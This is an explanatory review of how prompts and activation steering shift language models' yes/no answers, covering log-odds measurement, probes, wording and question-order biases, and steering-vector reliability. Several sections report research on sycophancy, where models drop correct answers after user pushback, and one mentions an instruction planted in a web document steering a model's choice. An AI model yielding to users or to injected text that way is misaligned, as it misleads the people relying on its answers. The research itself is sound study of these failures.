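# Activation steering and prompting as ways to control a language model's yes or no answers

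## What a yes or no commitment is and how it is measured and moved

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment), a program picks one, and the model runs again on the longer text. The two main ways to change its output without retraining it are prompting, which changes the text the model reads, and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the network (its activations) while it runs. Yes/no questions make the two methods easy to compare because the outcome fits on a single scale. Most of the research is recent, and much of it appears in preprints from 2025 and 2026. It uses models whose weights anyone can download, mostly with between 0.5 and 73 billion parameters.

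Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 such models questions like "Is chess a sport?". Each model had a standing instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult in a short opinion survey, with one word, Yes or No.

### From next-token probabilities to log-odds

At the point where the answer should begin, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total, which yields probabilities that add up to one. The word Yes has several entries in the vocabulary, since "Yes", "yes" and either form with a space in front are usually different tokens. Armstrong adds up the spellings on each side and compares the totals:

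$$\ell = \ln P_{\text{Yes}} - \ln P_{\text{No}}$$

Here $P_{\text{Yes}}$ is the total probability of all the spellings of Yes, $P_{\text{No}}$ is the same total for No, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. $\ell$ is the log-odds of Yes. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when Yes is more likely and negative when No is more likely. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns $\ell$ back into a probability of Yes, given that the answer is one of the two words. The log-odds don't show how likely the model is to give either answer at all. A model that puts 2% on Yes, 1% on No and 97% on the start of some longer sentence has log-odds of 0.69, the same as a model that puts two thirds on Yes and one third on No.

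*RAMP* (Zeng, Oiao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring models that answer questions about images, uses only the highest-scoring spelling of each answer instead of summing over all spellings. The two rules can favor different answers. For example, if one spelling of Yes has probability 0.30 and two others have 0.15 each, while No has 0.35 on one spelling and 0.05 on another, the sums give log-odds of +0.41, which favors Yes, and the maxima give −0.15, which favors No. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) discusses this problem as surface form competition, in which an answer's probability is spread over its written variants, so the top token can be misleading.

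The format of the question can matter far more than the spelling rule. Zeng and colleagues showed SmolVLM-256M, a very small vision model, a picture that contained a toothbrush and asked whether one was there. The model's log-odds of yes were −4.4 (a probability of 0.012) when they scored the bare words "yes" and "no", but +6.3 (0.998) when the prompt offered "A. yes" and "B. no" and they scored the letters. This is partly a weakness of tiny models. Switching formats changed whether the answer was right on 342 of 500 questions for SmolVLM-256M, but on only 33 of 500 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Still, because log-odds depend on the format, it makes little sense to compare two interventions measured in different formats.

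The first token does not always match what the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found a mismatch on multiple-choice opinion questions in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one, partly because the models refused to answer in the written text. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token can mislead. The most likely first token may lie outside the options, as in "I believe the answer is...", or it may match an option by accident, as "A" does in "A possible answer could be C". Accidental matches are probably less likely with a one-word Yes or No, but a refusal or a preamble can still make the measurement unreliable.

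### The word, the lean, the truth and the hidden answer

The word a model produces shows only the sign of the log-odds. From here on, commitment means both the sign and the size. A model at −0.1 and a model at −13 both print No, but the second is far harder to move. Large values are common. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 pairs of survey-style questions directly and got nearly all-or-nothing probabilities for 17 of 18 pairs. In about two thirds of the pairs in Armstrong's test data, the model put at least 0.99 on one answer to the second question when it was asked on its own. Kang concludes that nobody should treat such probabilities as the spread of opinion in a surveyed population without first checking that there is a spread.

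Confidence is the probability of whichever answer the model picks, so it can differ from the probability of Yes. When the probability of Yes is 0.05, the model's confidence in No is 0.95. Zeng and colleagues keep the two separate because the probability of Yes is tested against whether the true answer is yes, while confidence is tested against whether the chosen answer is right.

A confident answer may be false. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared ways of telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. With Qwen2-7B, P(True), the probability that a model gives to its own answer being true, scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets. It scored only 0.48 on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions that the model confidently asserts. A measure taken from the activations still reached 0.93 there. *Diagnosing Correctness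 Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) points out that whether an answer is correct usually matches whether the model later judges it correct. Only the exceptions, right answers that the model rejects and wrong ones that it endorses, can therefore show whether an internal signal tracks correctness or the model's judgement. "Is chess a sport?" avoids this problem because it has no answer key, which makes it a good question for studying commitment.

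The visible answer can also leave out part of what the network computed. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave Qwen 0.8B pairs of contradictory documents, for example on whether the first Pokémon game came out in 1996 or 1989. The prompt asked the model to describe any conflict before answering, but the model did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases. In most of the others, it gave one document's answer without mentioning the conflict. Yet the activations around the answer showed almost perfectly which document the model was drawing on. Assefa and Cho therefore treat registering a conflict, choosing a side and disclosing the conflict as separate events.

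Much evidence of this kind comes from probes. A probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as the correct answer. It reads the activations without affecting the run. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction a truth probe learns depends on the layer, the difficulty of the task and whether the prompt asks the model to judge correctness.

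*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a large gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model answers. Its questions describe worlds that defy common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In all eight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe recovered the answer that the stated evidence supported with at least 96.9% accuracy, while the models' own Yes or No was right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, on its verification task, a misplaced threshold on the output log-odds accounted for most of the gap between probe and answer. For example, if the log-odds were −1 whenever the truth was yes and −5 whenever it was no, the model would print No every time, but a cut-off at −3 instead of zero would get every question right without access to the activations. This explanation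 may not apply to the smoking example, but anyone claiming that a model knows an answer it fails to give should check the log-odds before looking at the activations. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and seeing what happens to the answer.

### The residual stream and how researchers edit it

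All the language models here are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP block, which works on each position separately. Both take the vector as input and add their outputs to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,057 terms in the sum at the last position in Llama-2-7B: the token's starting embedding, 1,024 attention-head outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

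The model rescales the final sum and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. Apart from the rescaling, each term therefore adds its own amount to the difference between two logits, which equals the difference in log probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore argue that log-odds are close to the natural unit of the model's computation. A component can easily add 1 to a logit difference but not 20 percentage points to a probability, because the change in probability depends on what everything else has contributed. *Forbidden Facts* also gives a statistical interpretation, in which the model is imagined as weighing evidence and the log-odds that a component adds are the weight of its evidence (a log Bayes factor).

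Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at chosen layers and positions, so $h$ becomes $h + c\,v$. The multiplier $c$ is the steering strength. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) built such vectors from the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

Ablation takes something away. In the form that matters most for yes/no answers, it removes the part of the activation that lies along one direction, or sets that part to an average value:

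$$h \leftarrow h - \big((h \cdot u) - m\big)\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $m$ is the replacement value, zero for plain removal. Steering shifts every input by the same amount along a direction. Ablation brings every input to the same value there, which wipes out the differences between them.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of saving activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and pasting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If Paris then becomes more likely relative to Rome, the copied activations carry information about the landmark.

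### Kinds of prompt

A system prompt is text that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role or manner. It can have large, unintended effects. In one *Forbidden Facts* test, Wang and colleagues added the words "from California" to the system prompt's description of the assistant. The probability that Llama-2-7B would name California as the state of the Golden Gate Bridge fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, a drop of 4.8 in the log-odds of that answer against all others.

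An instruction is an explicit request, such as one for a one-word answer. The main instruction in the same experiments forbade the correct word and cut the odds of that word more than a thousandfold on average, or by more than 6.9 in log-odds.

In-context examples are question and answer pairs that come before the real question. They show the model a format, but they can also bias it toward the answer they contain. In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-2-70B a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C". Judged by its first token, the model then chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it was only instructed to start with a letter.

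Lastly, an experimenter can write text into the model's own turn, and the model continues as though it had produced those words. Cappelletti and colleagues begin the current answer with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", which is called prefilling. Armstrong instead writes a complete Yes or No into an earlier turn, as the model's answer to a different question, and measures how far the next answer shifts.

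### What a push of +2 does

Suppose some intervention, whether a sentence in the prompt or a steering vector, adds 2 to the log-odds of Yes. The odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, wherever the model starts. The probabilities behave quite differently:

| Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability of Yes before | Probability of Yes after | Likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | No, then No |
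| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | undecided, then Yes |
| −8 | −6 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | No, then No |

The case in the bottom row is not unusual. Among Armstrong's models, the median commitment on a question asked alone was 13.0 for Qwen3-4B and 8.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. At such values, an intervention can have a large effect inside the network without changing the printed answer.

The number of flipped answers and the mean shift in log-odds can rank the same two interventions in opposite order. Suppose five questions have log-odds of −0.5 and five have log-odds of −8. An intervention that adds 1 to all ten flips five answers, with a mean shift of 1. Another that adds 6 only to the five at −8 flips none, but has a mean shift of 3.

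Milder versions of this occur in real experiments. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) scored the same patches in GPT-2 XL by probability and by logit difference. The relative effect at the last token of a sentence's subject was 4.33 on one measure and 1.22 on the other. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) scores its patches by the fraction of the logit difference they remove and by the share of predictions they flip, and prefers the former. The average logit difference in its task was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 90% of that would leave 0.35, which still favors the same answer, so a flip count would record no effect.

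Counting flips is the right choice when the flip itself matters. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steers models that decide whether to call a software tool, and it reports the share of decisions that change in each direction, which is what a user would notice. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise accept accuracy as a measure for confirming a finished hypothesis, but they advise against it for exploration, where several components may each contribute without any one of them changing the answer alone.

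Averages of either kind can hide movement in both directions. When Zeng and colleagues changed the answer format for SmolVLM-500M on 104 yes/no questions about charts, 40 answers went from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by only one point. A mean shift of +2 in log-odds could be +2 on every question, or +6 on half of them and −2 on the rest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) therefore reports both the size of the effect and the fraction of inputs that a steering vector moves the wrong way.

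Log-odds can also mislead, because an edit that simply damages the model pushes its probabilities towards uniform. If the log-odds of Yes start at −8, this raises them even though nothing in the edit favours Yes. Heimersheim and Nanda, who point out this problem, recommend looking at the two answers separately to see whether one has gained or the other has only lost.

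## How prompts move a yes or no answer

A model's answer to a yes/no question depends on the question's wording as well as its content. In surveys of people, the best-known wording effect is acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement the interviewer puts forward. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether language models share this bias, using five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and nine classification tasks on legal texts in English, German and Polish.

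Each question had five versions. The neutral one asked what kind of clause a contract contained and offered two words, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other four could only be answered Yes or No: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that...?", "Don't you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?".

In English, the yes/no version produced fewer answers equivalent to "Valid", the opposite of what we would expect if the models were acquiescent. The number of answers equivalent to "No" rose for every model. The smallest rise was 31%, for Llama-3.3-70B, from 48% of its answers to 63%. The largest was 203%, for Mistral-Small-24B, from 20% to 62%. There was no consistent pattern in German or Polish. In German, for example, the number rose by 220% for Mistral and fell by 24% for GPT-4o.

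Braun concludes that in English the models favor the word No whatever it means, but their combined answers to "Do you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?" show no clear preference for No in any of the five. A model that judged every clause the same way under both wordings would say Yes to exactly one of the two questions, so half of its answers would be Yes. In Braun's English counts, Yes makes up 60% to 65% of these answers for the four open-weight models and 49% for GPT-4o. Braun's main evidence is a questionable comparison with the neutral version. Four of the five models also said No to "Do you disagree...?" more often than they had chosen the second option in that version, although No now meant that the clause was valid.

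The rise from the neutral version is still real, but it has other possible causes. The neutral prompt always named the "Valid" option first, so a preference for the first option would have increased the number of "Valid" answers in that version but not in the yes/no version. Braun also tried only one prompt per version and used only legal texts.

### The same proposition in two opposite wordings

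Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, built opposite wordings into their design. They asked eight models about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages, and put each question both ways, as in "Was what Finn did wrong?" and the same question with "right". Let $q_1$ be the share of answers that call the act wrong when the question contains "wrong". Let $q_2$ be the share that call it wrong when the question contains "right", which now takes a No. Then

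$$s = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_1 - q_2}{2}$$

where $s$ is the judgement and $b$ is the wording bias, which Huang and colleagues call keying bias. A negative $b$ means a preference for no.

Here is an invented example:

| Question | Share of Yes | Share calling the act wrong | Log-odds of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong? | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.41 |
| Was it right? | 0.18 | 0.82 | −1.52 |

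The judgement is (0.60 + 0.82)/2 = 0.71, and the wording bias is (0.60 − 0.82)/2 = −0.11. The same calculation works in log-odds, where the bias is the average of the last column, −0.56. The model answers as though its judgement added 0.96 to the log-odds of "wrong" and something else subtracted 0.56 from the log-odds of Yes on both questions.

When a model is strongly committed to an answer, the same bias in log-odds produces a much smaller bias in probabilities. If the judgement contributed 8 instead of 0.96, the same −0.56 would leave $q_1$ at 0.9994 and $q_2$ at 0.9998, and the bias in probabilities, $b$, would be about −0.0002. A tiny $b$ can therefore mean that the model has no preference for either word, or that its commitment is too strong for the preference to change the probabilities much.

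Huang and colleagues found an average keying bias of −0.11, as in the example. The bias was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language, but its size varied a lot. Averaged over languages, it was −0.05 for two GPT-6 models and −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Models also tend to repeat the term used in the question, which could affect their answers. To measure this tendency without the words yes and no, Huang and colleagues had the models choose between letters that stood for full statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". Even with the order of the statements and the wording of the question balanced, the models favoured the statement containing the question's term, by 0.08 on average. In the yes/no format, this tendency would work against the preference for no, because repeating "wrong" means answering yes to "Was it wrong?". If it does occur there, the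 preference for the word no must be somewhat stronger than −0.11.

### The direction depends on the model

Models don't always lean towards No. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about inferences with words like "probably", "might" and "must". One example asks whether Savir might be at a party, given that he probably will be. Every question had a correct answer, so they could define bias as accuracy on questions where Yes was right minus accuracy on questions where No was right. The score ranges from −1 for a model that always answers No to +1 for one that always answers Yes.

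The scores ran from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Even within the Qwen 3 family, size did not predict the direction:

| Qwen 3 model | Bias towards Yes (+) or No (−) |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | +0.84 |
| 1.7B | +0.53 |
| 4B | −0.57 |
| 8B | +0.28 |
| 14B | −0.39 |
| 32B | −0.17 |

The 4B model used a constrained answer format because it often failed to say Yes or No without one, so its score is slightly less comparable to the other models' scores.

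A bias score near zero doesn't show that a model can do the task. Llama-3.1-8B had a bias of only +0.03, but its accuracy was close to chance whether the right answer was yes or no. Hasan and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on whichever answer it handled worse, and only nine of the 29 models did better than chance.

The three studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict one another. Together they give little reason to assume a default direction for an untested model.

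### Negation

Negative questions are harder to interpret because it is often unclear what a yes affirms. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", and "invalid" with "not valid", scoring both wordings in each pair as having the same right answer. Across the models, accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with the separate "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

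An accuracy of 17.5% on a two-way choice is too far below chance to come from confusion alone. English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, and a yes then means that the statement is correct. If Sonnet meant its answers that way, its accuracy would be about 82%, close to its result with the prefix. Hasan and colleagues mention this ambiguity, which may explain much of the drop in the strongest models.

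Huang and colleagues tested what a yes meant by having models begin with yes or no and then finish the sentence. A separate model classified what the whole sentence asserted, and a fixed rule interpreted the first word. The two interpretations disagreed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The wording of the negative question made a large difference. After "Don't you think it was wrong?", 99% of replies followed the convention in which yes means "it was wrong". After "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", only 22% followed the convention in which yes means "I agree" or "I oppose".

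Under negative questions, the keying bias changed sign in 19 of the 48 combinations of model and language, and its average shrank to −0.04. The fixed rule treats yes as always affirming the term in the question, so when a model uses yes to confirm the negative, the rule records the opposite of the model's judgement. This explains the result without a reversal of the bias itself.

The judgements expressed in the sentences barely changed. Across stories, they correlated at 0.94 with judgements from free replies, compared with 0.70 for judgements from the first word alone. The log-odds of Yes have the same weakness as the first word. After a negative question, a shift from −2 to +2 may mean only that the model is using Yes and No differently while still asserting the same thing.

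### The order and labels of the options

Most yes/no prompts list Yes before No, so an apparent preference for No can be a preference for the last option. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated the two by asking ten frontier models about moral dilemmas and varying both the verb (approve or oppose) and which answer came first. The paper reports the full difference between opposite wordings rather than half of it, so its scale runs from −1 to +1.

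Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when Yes came first, meaning that it usually said No both when asked whether it approved of a course of action and when asked whether it opposed it. Reversing the printed order showed that −0.70 of this score came from a tendency to choose the word No and −0.21 from a tendency to choose whichever option came second.

The direction of the position effect varied too. Both Gemini configurations favored the first option in this format, while the larger effects in Claude models favored the last. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects. The main exception was gpt-5-mini, which favored the last option by up to 23.3 percentage points in a yes/no format, but the first by up to 15.8 points when it restated its view in its own words. Correcting for the order effect measured in one format could therefore make the bias worse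 in another.

### The order of the questions

People's answers also depend on which questions they have just answered. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang uses as an example, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. For Gore, 68% called him honest when his question came first, and 60% did when it followed the one about Clinton.

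Kang ran the equivalent test on Qwen3-4B with 18 pairs of questions. Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer, then wrote each answer into the conversation as the model's own turn, asked the second question after it, and weighted the results by the probability of the first answer. Kang then repeated the test with the questions in the opposite order. The effect of question order therefore includes the effect of the model's own earlier answer, which is the subject of *Written Once, Read Differently*.

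The shifts were often far larger than in the Gallup poll. In each of the five pairs with Yes and No as answers, the probability of Yes changed by 0.49 or more on at least one question. The largest change was 0.99. The largest shift in each pair was towards Yes in two pairs and towards No in three, so asking a question second did not consistently favour either answer. In four of the 18 pairs, the probabilities hardly changed.

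Kang also checked a regularity from human surveys called the QQ equality. It holds when the probability that a person answers yes to one question and no to the other is the same whichever question comes first. In the Gallup poll, that probability was 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. For Qwen3-4B, the two probabilities differed by more than two percentage points in 13 of the 18 pairs.

A large order effect is weak evidence of how the model combines the questions, because a small push can flip an answer, as the nearly all-or-nothing probabilities reported earlier would suggest. The labels also mattered. On the pairs with A and B as answers, Kang swapped which letter stood for which option, and for one pair this changed the difference between the two orders from −0.56 to +0.92. The study covers only one small model, but its advice to swap the labels applies to any similar experiment.

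*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) also found order effects in a housing survey. Changing the order of questions about near and far developments shifted four models' estimates, while the shift among human respondents was not clearly different from zero. The study did not test whether the models were more sensitive to question order than the respondents were.

### Instructions and opinions

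A direct instruction can change the form of an answer but mostly preserve the judgement. When Huang and colleagues required replies to plain questions to begin with yes or no, the judgements from that first word correlated at 0.92 with those from unrestricted sentences. Other instructions change more than the form. When Kang had the model answer one pair of questions as a survey respondent from 1979 instead of evaluating them directly, the pair's combined order effect, the sum of the two shifts in probability, rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

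A user can change a model's answer by stating an opinion, without giving any instruction. Researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested only multiple-choice questions that a model still answered correctly after the options were swapped, which makes lucky guesses less likely. It then counted how many of these answers changed in response to at least one wrong opinion from the user. In all three models, opinions spread over several rounds of conversation changed more answers than a single statement did.

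### From persuasive text to the chosen option

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of change inside the network. They used factual questions with four options and placed a passage arguing for one wrong option before the choices. For the internal analysis, they kept questions that the models answered correctly without the passage and incorrectly with it. They then ran the model on the persuasive prompt, replacing one component's output at a time with that component's output from a neutral prompt.

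Most replacements had almost no effect, but those at a few attention heads in the middle layers restored much of the probability of the correct answer. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads. In Llama-3, head 24 in layer 17 had the strongest effect.

An attention head selects earlier positions and copies information from them to the current position. To find out which step persuasion interferes with, Sun and colleagues restored only the attention pattern of the Llama-3 head and left the copied content as it was. This raised the probability of the correct option by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output. The persuasive passage therefore works mainly by shifting the head's attention to a different option, which the head then copies.

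The attention itself depends largely on one number per option. Sun and colleagues approximate the score that the head gives to option $j$ as

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot h)\,(u_q^{\top} W u_k)\,(u_k \cdot h_j)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at the last position, $h_j$ is the residual stream at option $j$, and $W$ is the matrix the head uses to compare positions. The directions $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on $u_k \cdot h_j$, the amount of the "routing feature" at that option. When Sun and colleagues raised this feature for a chosen option inside the decision heads, the model picked that option more often. Random directions had a negligible effect.

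Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and set the feature at the options. To test this link, Sun and colleagues patched the earlier layers while holding the decision heads' attention fixed, and most of the change in the answer disappeared. They found the same mechanism in four model families, and also when the persuasive text was a direct instruction, inserted into a web document, to choose that document as the best source.

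This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from questions with four listed options. The decision heads copy one of those options from the prompt, whereas a prompt that asks "Is chess a sport?" may not contain the words Yes and No. Even when it does, the persuasive passage may argue for a claim without using either word. We can't assume that the same heads handle yes/no answers until someone tests this by patching them on yes/no questions.

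Sycophancy may also have more than one internal form. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared two kinds in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In the factual kind, the model corrects a user's false claim, then accepts it after the user objects. In the opinion kind, the model drops its neutral position and endorses the user's view. They trained a probe to tell sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies of one kind and tested it on the other, where a score of 0.5 again means chance.

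In Gemma-3-12B, the probes scored 0.87 and 0.91 on the kind they had not been trained on, only slightly below their scores on their own kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, their scores fell from above 0.9 to 0.70 and 0.61. Baez and colleagues also built steering vectors from the two kinds. These vectors pointed in similar directions in Gemma (cosine similarity +0.84) and were nearly unrelated in Llama (−0.11).

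These activations come from the end of the finished reply, after the model has already written that it agrees, so the probes may partly detect the agreement in the text instead of the process that led to it. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that a single "sycophancy direction" would not work equally well in both. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) likewise report in *Gotta Catch them all* that three proposed forms of sycophancy were perfectly separable inside a model from layer 14 onward, although a classifier given only the text was right 57.8% of the time.

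### A changed judgement or a changed habit

Suppose adding a sentence to the prompt raises the share of Yes to "Was it wrong?" from 0.60 to 0.80 in the earlier example, a shift of about +0.98 in log-odds. The model may now judge the act more harshly, or it may just be more likely to say yes in general, and either change could produce the same answer to this one question.

The opposite question, "Was it right?", can help distinguish a change in judgement from a change in habit. Its Yes share started at 0.18. If the sentence changed only the judgement, and by the same amount on both questions, the share should fall to about 0.08. If it changed only the habit, the share should rise to about 0.37. A result in between would mean that the sentence changed both.

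Even this test can fail to detect a bias. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased when Huang compared "approve" with "oppose", scoring −0.08. But when Huang replaced "Yes" and "No" with neutral letters and balanced the letters, their order and the wording, the model leaned by +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A bias against the word "yes" could have offset this tendency in the ordinary format.

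A new sentence in a prompt can affect everything the model computes after it. When a user writes "I think it was wrong", the model may give more weight to the case against the act, repeat the word "wrong", or agree with the user. An experimenter can measure this mixture of effects afterwards with better questions, but can't use the prompt to produce one effect without the others.

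## How steering vectors move a yes or no answer

Unlike a new sentence in a prompt, a steering vector makes a single change, which the experimenter sets in advance. That change may not be the one the experimenter intended.

The usual steering vector is a difference in means. Turner and colleagues built theirs from a single pair of prompts, so anything peculiar to those two prompts ended up in the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Many later studies of two-option questions follow much the same procedure:

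1. Write questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour of interest and one that shows its opposite. To study whether a model accepts changes to itself, for example, one question asks it to consent to using more slang.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with each answer already written in, and save the residual stream at one layer, at the position of the answer token.
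3. Subtract the two activations for each question, then average the differences.
4. Choose a layer and a steering strength on questions that play no part in step 3 or in the final test.
5. On a new question, with no answer written in, add the vector to the residual stream at the point where the answer should begin.
6. Compare the log-odds with and without the vector.

Step 3 amounts to

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

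where $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for question $i$ with the answer that shows the behaviour and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation with the opposite answer. Step 5 then adds $c\,v$, with $c$ the steering strength as before. At a strength of 1, the vector moves the average $h^{-}$ exactly onto the average $h^{+}$.

The vector stabilises fairly quickly as the number of questions grows. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on Llama-2-7B chat, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most behaviours. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

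### When the vector encodes the word

If the behaviour always goes with Yes in a yes/no dataset, $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$ differ in the answer word as well as in the behaviour, so the average difference contains both.

Suppose a model's activation consists of only two numbers. One is higher when the answer is cautious, and the other is higher when the answer is Yes:

| Question | Activation after Yes | Activation after No | Cautious minus incautious |
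|---|---|---|---|
| Would you check the brakes before driving? | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | (2, 4) |
| Would you drive without checking the brakes? | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | (2, −4) |

If all the training questions resemble the one in the top row, the vector is (2, 4), which points mostly toward the word Yes. An equal mix of the two kinds of question gives (2, 0), because the word differences cancel.

Now suppose the later layers add half of the word number to the log-odds of Yes on every question. They also add half of the caution number where Yes is the cautious answer, and subtract half of it where No is. At a strength of 1, the two vectors have these effects:

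| Training questions | Vector | Shift in log-odds of Yes where Yes is cautious | Shift where No is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes always cautious | (2, 4) | +3 | +1 |
| Balanced | (2, 0) | +1 | −1 |

The unbalanced vector looks three times as strong when tested only on questions where Yes is the cautious answer. On the other questions, it makes the model less cautious.

Real activations strongly reflect the answer token. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions, the points always separated by whether the answer was A or B. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the network. For questions about refusing requests, this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10 of Llama 2 7B.

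Balancing the answers is the standard remedy, but it only partly solves the problem. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested 40 datasets on two chat models from 2023 and 2024. In many of the datasets, the two options were Yes and No, labelled A and B. They shuffled the options so that the behaviour was paired equally often with each word and each letter. The vectors still generally had a larger effect when the behaviour was paired with Yes, although the pattern varied between datasets. Many datasets also showed a preference for A or B, but not consistently for the same letter.

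In the toy example, this would be like a balanced vector that raises the log-odds of Yes by 1.6 when Yes is the cautious answer and lowers them by 0.4 when No is. That equals a push of 1.0 towards caution plus a shift of 0.6 towards Yes whatever the question asks. Balancing cancels the average difference between the two words in the training data, but it can't make the later layers respond equally strongly to both. Correcting for the model's original preference for Yes wouldn't help either, as Tan and colleagues point out, because the bias is in how far the answer moves, not where it starts.

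### Questions that move the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 of these datasets with Llama-2-7B chat, a model from 2023. (This is Joschka Braun, not the author of the acquiescence study.) For each behaviour, they built the vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On roughly a third of all the test questions, steering made the answer that showed the behaviour less likely. The share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

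In Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues found that adding the sycophancy vector lowered even the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Subtracting the vector also lowered the probability, to 0.56. By contrast, adding the vector for accepting changes raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

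Tan and colleagues also tested vectors built under one prompt on another, such as one that told the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the new one, but the effect was smaller on average. They worked best where the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This limits their usefulness, since people usually want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

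### What predicts reliable steering

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work. The thesis gives a longer account of the same experiments, so it isn't independent evidence.

One predictor of how well steering works is agreement. Each training question gives a difference, $h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}$, and agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the final vector. Behaviours with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions whose answers moved the wrong way. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, many of the differences were almost at right angles to the final vector.

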